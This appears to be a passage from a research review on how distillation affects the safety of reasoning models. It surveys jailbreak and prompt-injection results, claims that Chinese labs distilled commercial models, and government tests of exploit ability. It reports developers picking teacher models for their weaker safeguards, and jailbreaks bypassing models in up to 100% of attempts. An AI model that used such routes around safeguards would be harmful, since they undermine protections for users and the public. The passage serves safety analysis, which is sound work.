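*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses four sets of harmful tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge, to compare the 70-billion-parameter student with the Llama model it started from. AirBench has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The other three sets test help with cyberattacks (MITRE), misuse of a tool that runs code, and attempts to trick another model into revealing information or running malware (phishing). The table shows the share of tasks that each model handled safely, so higher is better.

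| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| MITRE | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student did worse than the original Llama on all four tests. The drop on the code interpreter test is far too large to be chance, and the AirBench result is also reliable because the test has many prompts. The evidence from the other two tests is weaker. MITRE has 377 tasks, so a difference of 5 points could be chance, and on the phishing test the original Llama behaved safely in only 8 of 200 conversations.

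R1's own scores complicate the explanation, because copying the finished R1 could account for much of the student's loss on one test but little of it on the other. A perfect copy of R1 would have lost about 21 points on the code interpreter test, where the student lost 27. On AirBench, a perfect copy would have lost about 1 point, and the student lost 7. The checkpoint that wrote the reasoning samples may have been less safe than R1, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it.

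They also tried two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has to process.

| Attack success rate | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 82.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% |
| Prompt injection | 25.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |

The student became more vulnerable to prompt injection but slightly less vulnerable to jailbreaks, ending up within about a point of R1 on both. This looks more like a student taking on its teacher's strengths and weaknesses than a general loss of refusals. But R1 had trained on the same supervised data, so that data could explain the similarity even if the student copied nothing that R1 learned later. The jailbreak figures are also uncertain, since another result in the paper implies a rate of about 71% for the student.

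Zhou and colleagues' own jailbreak result contradicts their conclusion that distillation made the model less safe in every test. The distilled model's lower safety scores did not come with less over-refusal. In one over-refusal test, it fully complied with 94.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 96.8% for the original Llama.

When the student and Llama both answered a harmful AirBench prompt unsafely, two reward models rated the student's answer as more helpful to the person asking. The student also scored somewhat higher on phishing skill, with 1.96 out of 5 against Llama's 1.61. An unsafe-response rate doesn't capture this kind of change because it counts vague and detailed harmful answers equally.

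### A mixed result in Chinese

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), from the telecommunications company China Unicom, tested all six students in Chinese. The team used multiple-choice questions to measure whether a model could identify risky content, and open-ended questions to measure how it answered risky requests. They compared each student with the chat version of the model it came from.

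| Measure | Chat models, average | Students, average | Llama 3.3 70B | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content identified | 76.2% | 74.0% | 87.4% | 82.6% |
| Risky questions refused | 60.7% | 59.4% | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Responsible answers | 55.6% | 50.7% | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| Harmful answers | 5.6% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

On average, the students were about two points worse at identifying risky content, but they gave fewer harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues treat the comparison as before and after distillation, which is correct only for the 70B student. DeepSeek trained the other five from base models rather than the chat versions, so for those five it compares DeepSeek's data with the full post-training that Qwen's and Llama's developers gave the same base models.

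Distillation lowered the 70B student's score for identifying risky content by 5 points but halved its rate of harmful answers. The percentages fit a set of 463 open questions, so harmful answers fell from 32 to 16. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese in pretraining and that DeepSeek's data helped it understand the questions. If so, the gain may reflect better Chinese more than better safety, and it would not carry over to English.

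Much of the average improvement came from the smallest pair, where the chat model gave harmful answers to 15.8% of questions and the student to 7.1%. The Qwen 14B and 32B chat models gave no harmful answers, while the students built on the same base models gave harmful answers to about 1% of questions. All six students were worse than the chat models at identifying discriminatory content. The 7B student scored 36% in that category, compared with 62% for the chat version.

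### The same data in six students

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested R1 and the six students in English on 310 plainly harmful requests from StrongReject and 250 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. They used the classifier Llama Guard to judge the responses. They also tested the students without their usual reasoning, by starting each response with an empty reasoning section so that the model went straight to its answer. The figures are again the share of safe responses.

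| Model | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | StrongReject, no reasoning | WildJailbreak, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 19.2% | 48.8% | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 7B student | 36.4% | 49.6% | 99.7% | 89.2% |
| Llama 8B student | 46.6% | 48.8% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Qwen 14B student | 42.8% | 54.8% | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen 32B student | 50.5% | 57.2% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama 70B student | 55.3% | 67.2% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
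| R1 | 84.7% | 62.8% | not tested | not tested |

With normal reasoning, every student was much less safe than R1 on the plainly harmful requests. On jailbreaks the gap was smaller, and the 70B student did slightly better than R1. One would expect roughly this pattern if R1's brief harmlessness training taught it to refuse obviously harmful requests but gave it little protection against disguised ones. R1 is almost ten times the size of the largest student, so size could also account for part of the gap on StrongReject.

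All six students trained on the same prompts and answers, so their coverage of harmful prompts was identical. Yet the five raw students' scores on StrongReject ranged from 19% to 51%. The differences must come from the starting models, their size or the training settings. Among the four Qwen students, larger models were safer.

The 70B student began with Meta's safety training but scored only 5 points higher on StrongReject than the raw 32B student. Either little of Meta's training survived or it did not carry over to a model that reasons before answering. In a separate comparison, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the safer of two responses in 350 pairs. It chose the original Llama 3.3 in 45.7% of pairs and the student in 32.3%. The student won 76.6% of the time against the Llama 3.1 70B base model, so distillation had not removed all of the benefit of Meta's safety training.

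Jiang and colleagues did not test the base models of the five raw students, so their results cannot show whether distillation made those students more or less safe.

### Refusals that disappear during reasoning

Without reasoning, even the raw students answered nearly all the harmful requests safely. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the missing-prompts explanation, because skipping the reasoning should not have helped much if the students had never learned to refuse.

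Part of the improvement comes from the way the test was scored. Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning and the answer together, so a student could fail by discussing harmful details in its reasoning and then refusing. When they scored the two parts separately on StrongReject, across the students and R1, they found:

- 41.1% of responses had safe reasoning and a safe answer.
- 22.4% had unsafe reasoning but a safe answer.
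- 1.7% had safe reasoning but an unsafe answer.
- 34.8% were unsafe in both parts.

When judged only on their final answers, the models were unsafe 36.5% of the time instead of 58.9%. That is still far above the rates without reasoning, so the reasoning must also have changed many of the final answers.

Zhou and colleagues report that the R1 models refused when their reasoning raised a safety concern and concluded that the request was unsafe. The models complied when their reasoning raised no concern or concluded that the request was acceptable. Ordinary chat models usually refuse immediately, without reasoning first.

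The training data may therefore have lacked reasoning about whether to help, rather than refusals in general. The students were trained on more than 600,000 examples of reasoning about how to solve a problem, and perhaps none of them considered whether to help, so the students may treat a harmful request as another problem to solve. DeepSeek's instructions for the general data could have strengthened this tendency, because they called for reasoning that begins by working out what the user truly needs.

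The refusals that appear without reasoning might come from the base models or from the general samples, some of which had no reasoning. The students without reasoning may also have refused too often, which StrongReject does not test.

Jiang and colleagues also forced the students to reason for much longer than usual, which raised the 70B student's score on StrongReject from 55.3% to 86.9%, but the 1.5B student's only from 19.2% to 31.0%. The larger students seem able to recognize a harmful request if they reason for longer, even though their training data probably contained few examples of doing so.

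### Adding harmful prompts afterwards

Jiang and colleagues then trained two of the students on the kind of prompts DeepSeek had left out. They took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak's training data, sampled five responses to each from the 70B student, and kept a prompt only if all five were safe. The dataset, also called SafeChain, has 40,000 examples, of which 17,888 (45%) are harmful requests. For comparison, they paired the same 40,000 prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, which contain no long reasoning.

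| Student and training data | StrongReject, safe | WildJailbreak, safe | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, no extra data | 36.4% | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 7B, 70B student's answers | 53.4% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 7B, GPT-3.5's answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 8B, no extra data | 46.6% | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 8B, 70B student's answers | 62.3% | 62.8% | 40.5% |
| Llama 8B, GPT-3.5's answers | 98.1% | 97.2% | 17.4% |

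The 70B student's answers made both models moderately safer without lowering their LiveCodeBench scores. GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts made them almost completely safe on these tests but cut their LiveCodeBench scores by more than half. On two other coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, both models improved with either set of answers. Since the two datasets used the same prompts, the form and source of the answers mattered a great deal.

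Training on GPT-3.5's short answers may have made the students stop reasoning. This would explain their lower LiveCodeBench scores, and why their safety scores are so close to the ones they got before this training when they skipped reasoning. If so, much of the apparent safety gain came from the missing reasoning rather than from the new harmful prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the students on about 50,000 examples, a mix of safety instructions and reasoning samples. On their Chinese tests, the students' average score for identifying risky content rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, and harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. No student lost more than about 4 points on any of three reasoning tests. STAR-1, another safety dataset for fine-tuning these students, is much smaller.

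These results support the view that DeepSeek could have made its distilled models safer, with little downside, by including harmful prompts. They don't show that leaving those prompts out caused the whole problem, since extra safety data can improve a model whatever made it unsafe. The measured gain also depends on the judge. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, two judge models gave results that differed by around 10%.

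### Open reasoning datasets

Other groups soon published reasoning data on similar subjects. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) developed recipes for training data in mathematics, code and science. Open-R1, a project to reproduce DeepSeek's work openly, began with mathematics problems, and s1 used 1,000 difficult questions, most of them in mathematics. Safety was not a main subject in any of these collections. As with DeepSeek, this is probably because the projects aimed to improve reasoning, and problems are easiest to filter when a program can check the answers.

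The models Jiang and colleagues tested include one from this wave, Sky-T1. Its developers trained it on solutions that QwQ, another reasoning model, from the Qwen team, generated for mathematics, coding, science and puzzle questions. Both models started from the aligned chat model Qwen2.5 32B Instruct.

| Model | StrongReject, safe | WildJailbreak, safe |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ (teacher) | 97.1% | 64.0% |
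| Sky-T1 (student) | 51.4% | 50.4% |

QwQ handled nearly all of the StrongReject requests safely, but the student trained on its answers to harmless prompts failed on almost half of them. An unsafe teacher therefore cannot explain the student's result, as it might for R1's students. This is one of the clearest cases in which a student did not learn a safe teacher's behaviour on harmful prompts by training on its answers to harmless ones.

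The comparison has two weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5 32B Instruct itself, so we don't know how much safety the student lost. The version of Sky-T1 they tested had also been trained further to shorten its reasoning, which may have affected its safety too.

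## Large-scale sampling of commercial models in 2025 and 2026

The teams that trained students on answers from R1 or QwQ copied models whose weights anyone can download. A commercial model is harder to copy because its provider can inspect the prompts, block some of them and close accounts. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government nonetheless accused Chinese developers of sampling commercial models on a far larger scale than was done for Alpaca or ShareGPT. Anthropic also argued that the resulting models lack their teachers' safeguards.

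### Who collected answers, and how many

In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also named Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai).

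| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | By February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | By February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | By February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions and other conversations |
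| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, it would have produced as many exchanges as Alpaca has examples (52,002) about every 25 minutes. But many exchanges never became training examples. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already extracted.

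The US government's account also appeared in September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and they call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both US models came out in the second half of that year. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model, to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the company's more restricted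 Mythos models, and that was an attempt by Zhipu on Fable.

### What the prompts asked for

Anthropic does not break down the prompts by kind, so outsiders cannot calculate the coverage of harmful prompts as Zhao and colleagues did for ShareGPT. In principle, scale could make up for low coverage. At Alpaca's rate of about one harmful prompt in 10,000, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would include about 15,000 harmful prompts, more than the 12,000 harmlessness questions in R1's reinforcement learning data. But a developer that writes prompts to improve one skill may send no harmful ones.

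Most of the prompts seem to have been of this targeted kind. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt is an instruction to Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. It is harmless and stood out only because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The agencies' lists for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun also include legal work, creative writing, mathematics and customer service, but nothing about refusals or safety.

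DeepSeek did send politically sensitive prompts, asking Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably did this to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek was specifying the kind of answer it wanted from Claude, and a student model trained on those answers would learn to avoid topics that Claude itself might discuss.

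Zhipu's cybersecurity prompts are more relevant here because they were dual-use. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu turned public data on software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to collect solutions from Fable but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results. It then used another US company's leading model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees switched to these models specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

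Zhipu's data may therefore cover dual-use prompts much better than Alpaca or ShareGPT did, but that would not necessarily make a student model safer. If Zhipu kept only correct solutions to capture-the-flag challenges, as DeepSeek did with R1's reasoning problems, it discarded every refusal. If it chose a teacher for its weak safeguards, the teacher would also have refused less often. The effect on the student would resemble that of training on the ShareGPT copies from which hobbyists deleted refusals.

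### Why outsiders seldom get a considered refusal

A developer copying a commercial model has little reason to ask it for help with a crime. Training on Claude's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent would not improve the copy's coding score, and the developer could easily write a similar refusal. The commercial model's answers to dual-use prompts would be more useful, because the developer would find those harder to write without the model.

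Harmful prompts also put the developer's access at risk. Anthropic uses some classifiers to detect misuse and others to detect distillation. When the company is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. Thousands of requests about weapons would make an account more conspicuous, and the developer could lose the access it needs to send coding prompts.

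Even a developer willing to take that risk might not get the model's own answer. Commercial services often run a separate classifier that can block a request before the model responds. The developer then records a block, although the model might have given a careful partial answer. A passage from Anthropic, quoted in a blog post (Willison, 2026), implies that Fable 5 visibly falls back to a different model when its safeguards detect certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation. A developer whose requests triggered these safeguards would therefore collect another model's answers.

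In the same passage, Anthropic describes safeguards against using Fable to develop competing models. These safeguards make its answers less effective without telling the user. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that US companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers.

Reasoning is even harder to obtain. R1's students may have lacked examples of reasoning about whether to help, and Claude's private reasoning before a refusal could supply them, but Claude now gives users only a summary of this reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, estimates that newer measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a similar estimate for reasoning alone, with distillers extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens than before.

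The separate classifier also limits what distillation can copy. If a service is safe partly because a filter blocks dangerous requests, a student that imitated the model perfectly would still be less safe than the service, and adding more harmful prompts to the imitation data would not close that part of the gap.

### Conversations bought from resellers

Developers can use prompts that other people wrote. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from intermediaries, such as third-party applications, that gave people access to Claude and logged their conversations. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up its own reseller to collect conversations with US models.

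Other companies allegedly used their own customers' conversations. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing much the same. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their sessions through Claude to produce training data.

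These logs differ from public share-link collections such as ShareGPT because the users did not choose which conversations to share, and most of them probably did not know that anyone was collecting their conversations. In this respect the logs resemble WildChat, which had a much higher rate of flagged prompts than ShareGPT. Such logs should contain requests that a developer would never write for a coding dataset.

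Some of Anthropic's examples support this. A Moonshot customer that Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military asked for an analysis of surveillance footage to determine whether a tracked person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers who were building a system for a Chinese police force to compare people's movements with police records. Anthropic does not report whether Claude helped with either. If it did, a student model trained on these exchanges would learn to help with such requests too.

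Even if only one in 1,000 of Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests were harmful, the log would contain about 300 harmful requests, slightly more than Kim and Kim's 256 safety examples. The real rate could be much lower, though, because DeepSeek selected customers who were using coding tools, and many of Xiaomi's conversations were coding sessions. Claude's classifiers would also have blocked some of the harmful requests, and a company looking for useful training data would probably discard those exchanges.

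### Testing the claim that copied models lack safeguards

In February, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation "lack necessary safeguards" and were unlikely to retain Claude's. In September, it said that Claude's safeguards do not transfer, and that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even from exchanges that contain little about those subjects. It cited its own research but gave no figures. In October, it said that companies had released distilled models without proportionally robust safeguards.

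Outsiders can test the October claim by examining the released models. To test whether safeguards transfer, they would need versions of the same student model from before and after it was trained on Claude's answers, and the accused companies have not published both versions.

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested some of DeepSeek's models and found them far more susceptible than leading US models to agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions hidden in a document or email take control of an AI agent. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models helped with phishing, malware and other prohibited uses in 95% to 100% of tests with publicly available jailbreak prompts, compared with 5% to 12% for the US models.

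The DeepSeek models were V3.1 and two versions of R1, and the US models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Anyone can download gpt-oss and run it without OpenAI's filters. If the gpt-oss result was within the range of the other US models, external filters cannot explain the whole difference between the US and DeepSeek models.

DeepSeek's next major model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did no better. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that attackers with little skill could bypass its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts. The tests covered cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged. However, weak resistance to jailbreaks is not unique to the accused companies' models, since most of Zhou and colleagues' jailbreaks also worked on Meta's Llama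 3.3 70B, despite its safety training.

Zhipu's results are more mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that asked for software exploits and did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

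CAISI tested the US models with their developers' external classifiers switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any filters that Zhipu might add to its service. This reflects how people can use each model, since anyone can download GLM-5.2, but it does not measure how much safer the US models' answers are without the classifiers. CAISI also points out that people who download a model can remove its refusals altogether, which is true of any open-weight model, whether or not its developer used distillation.

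In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. The model completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the assessment does not compare how often the models refuse.

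The results for GLM-5.3 come from a post by Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards, but that result may reflect Claude's external classifiers as well as its own refusals.

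These tests support the claim that several of the accused companies released models with weak safeguards, but they don't show that distillation was the cause. DeepSeek and Zhipu both allegedly distilled US models, yet CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 appeared more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. Differences in the companies' own safety training could explain this. GLM-5.2 also came out on June 16, before or during the exchanges that Anthropic counted for Zhipu, so those exchanges can have contributed little to the model.

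### The developers' own safety training

None of these companies has to rely on a US model's refusals. DeepSeek gave R1 some harmlessness training, although in DeepSeek's own tests, R1 still gave unsafe answers to most jailbreaks. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Zhipu said these measures were meant to distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs and authorised security testing. According to KrASIA, Zhipu also delayed the public release by about two weeks for more security checks and initially limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users.

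Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that this was not enough, at least against deliberate attacks. Critics told Baptista and Chen that such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model. The screening and monitoring systems are especially easy to leave out because they are separate from the weights.

GLM-5.2's results fit the idea that a company's own safety training can make up for the missing prompts more easily for blunt requests than for dual-use ones. Deciding when to help with an exploit requires many fine distinctions, and Zhipu may have had few examples of a careful model making them.

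But Zhipu may also have wanted its models to help with such tasks. When it launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have access to advanced cyber-defence tools, and cyber defence includes finding and testing exploits. Compliance with every exploit task could therefore be a policy choice rather than a result of missing prompts.

### Missing cyber prompts and weaker cyber skills

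Blocked prompts might also limit what a student model can do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as an explanation for Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, against 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Claude's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few answers to such requests. Kimi K3 could therefore have learned general programming from Claude without learning to develop the most serious exploits.

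The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Difficult tests often separate models more than easy ones do, and Moonshot might trail on exploits for other reasons. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also count against the explanation. If blocked prompts had held back the model's cyber skills in particular, one would expect them to lag behind its other abilities. But CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

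Anthropic's view that dangerous abilities can develop from general reasoning also conflicts with The Decoder's explanation, unless general reasoning transfers only partly to those abilities. Zhipu evidently thought targeted prompts were worth collecting. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model after Zhipu's cyber campaign, but the improvement may have had other causes.

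### How much the distilled data matters

Anthropic wrote in February that these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that large-scale distillation has made development cheaper and significantly faster.

The agencies call distillation legitimate and useful. Anthropic also calls it legitimate and widely used, but objects to companies doing it covertly and without permission. It is less clear how much these companies benefit. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats this as the central question raised by Anthropic's February accusations. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to train R1's students. The counts for summer 2026 are far larger, but they measure how much the companies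 collected, which is a poor guide to how much their models improved.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in the dispute, because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips and argued in February that the distillation campaigns strengthen the case for them. Its warning that copied models are dangerous gives governments a safety reason to restrict its competitors. CAISI is part of the US government, which has made the same accusations, though CAISI also reported results favourable to Zhipu.

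The missing refusals in the distilled data are only one possible cause of these models' weak safeguards, even if distillation was central to building them. Each company also chose what other data to use, how much safety training to add and whether to release the weights.

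## Distillation inside a developer, with safety prompts in the mix

Leading AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic. A developer doing this avoids most of the obstacles facing a company that copies Claude. Nobody blocks its prompts or closes its accounts, and it can record the teacher's own answer to any harmful request. But a developer that has harmful prompts may still leave them out of the distillation data, as DeepSeek did with R1's students.

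Technical reports usually describe the distillation method but give few details about the prompts. A few developers have published their prompt mixes, which are the best guides to what an unpublished mix might contain.

### What the teacher's owner has

A company that runs a chatbot may be able to use its own traffic, including requests that users would never have shared and requests that the model refused. It also has red-team prompts, written by people whose job is to make the model misbehave. Borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, help it limit over-refusal.

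A developer with a written policy on what to refuse can check each of the teacher's answers against it, then rewrite or discard the bad ones. An outsider who trains a model on a log also copies the teacher's failures, such as its answers to the jailbreaks that worked in WildChat. The developer can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. After distillation, it can test the student and train it further on whatever it gets wrong.

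The company also still has the data that made the teacher safe. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, point out that developers rarely release such data, even when they release the weights. To see how much the data help, they fine-tuned four aligned chat models on five ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and medical exam questions. In the runs that included safety data, a tenth of the examples were safety data from a single source. The table shows the average share of harmful answers after fine-tuning, across four safety test sets.

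| Safety data in the mix | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Aegis (public dataset) | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails (public dataset) | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| The model's original safety data | 0.60% | not public | not public | not public |
| Data written by the model itself | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

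The original data helped OLMo 2, but that model had little safety to regain. BeaverTails did much more harm. All of its examples concern safety, yet adding them made three of the four models far less safe than adding nothing, probably because its answers were less careful than the models' own. Harmful prompts protect a student only if they are paired with good answers, which a developer with a safe teacher can easily produce.

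The last row shows that people who have a model's weights but not its original data can still get some of this advantage. Fang and colleagues had each model write safety prompts and answer them. A second model flagged the unsafe answers, usually fewer than 10%, and the researchers replaced these with safe answers, which they oversampled. This worked about as well as the original data for OLMo 2, the only model on which they could compare the two.

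In Fang and colleagues' experiment, training on GSM8K alone raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak, which includes disguised requests, from 10.5% to 22.9%. This qualifies Cao and colleagues' finding that training on GSM8K did little harm to a Llama model's refusals. A student might lose its resistance to jailbreaks while still refusing blunt requests.

### Qwen3

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team distilled six of its Qwen3 models from the two largest. The six have 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and the two largest have 32 billion and 235 billion.

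The large models went through four stages after pretraining:

1. The team fine-tuned them on long examples of reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions in mathematics and code.
3. More fine-tuning taught them to answer either with or without visible reasoning.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task.

The small models skipped these stages and went through two phases of distillation instead. In the first, called off-policy distillation, the student trained on answers that the teachers had already written. In the second, on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and the team trained it to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. One common form of the on-policy objective is

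L(S) = E over x in D, y from S(·|x) of the sum over t of KL( T(·|x, y before t) || S(·|x, y before t) )

Here x is a prompt, y is the student's answer to it, and "y before t" is the part of that answer before token t. At every token, the teacher's probabilities show what it would write next given the student's text so far. The student therefore gets corrections for its own mistakes, which may never occur in the teacher's answers.

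For a harmful prompt, the most important correction probably comes at the start of the response. If the student begins with "Sure", the loss there is large, because a safe teacher would give nearly all its probability to the opening of a refusal. If the student is already several sentences into a compliant answer, the same teacher might continue it, and the student would learn little about stopping.

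This only helps if D contains harmful prompts. The Qwen team says it sampled prompts but does not say where they came from or what kind they were. Its description of the large models' training is no more specific about safety. The second round of reinforcement learning trained them to follow instructions, use the right format, match human preferences, use tools and handle specialised tasks. The human preference data may well have favoured refusals of harmful requests, but the team does not say so. It describes the aim as greater helpfulness and engagement and better style.

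The report also does not compare teacher and student on safety. Its "alignment" benchmarks measure instruction following, writing and general preference, and none of the benchmarks it lists for the finished models tests responses to harmful requests. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the team also doesn't specify which part of the vocabulary it used when matching probabilities. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for Qwen's small vision models, again without saying which prompts the team used.

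These omissions are unfortunate because Qwen3 would be a good test case. The team doesn't describe any safety training for the small models after distillation. If that account is complete, the small models' refusals must come from pretraining, from harmful prompts in the distillation data, or from habits learned on harmless prompts that carried over to harmful ones. Anyone can download both the teachers and the students, so outsiders could at least measure the gap between them.

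*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) suggests that the on-policy phase could matter for safety. The researchers used a dataset of safety prompts to distill a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, into an ordinary student of the same size. On-policy distillation brought the student's robustness close to the teacher's and largely preserved its general knowledge. Off-policy distillation sometimes left the student less robust than conventional safety training would have. Both methods used the same teacher, so including safety prompts did not guarantee a safe student. An outsider who has only the teacher's text can use only off-policy distillation, the weaker method.

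### Gemma 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says more about safety than Qwen's but less about distillation. It covers five open models with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters and describes their post-training as similar to Gemma 3's. For Gemma 3, Google reported distilling from a large instruction-tuned teacher and then using reinforcement learning. The Gemma 4 models were therefore probably distilled too, although the Gemma 4 report does not name a teacher.

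Google filtered the post-training data to remove examples with unsafe or toxic answers. This kind of filtering keeps a teacher's refusals. Hobbyists did the opposite when they deleted refusals from ShareGPT data.

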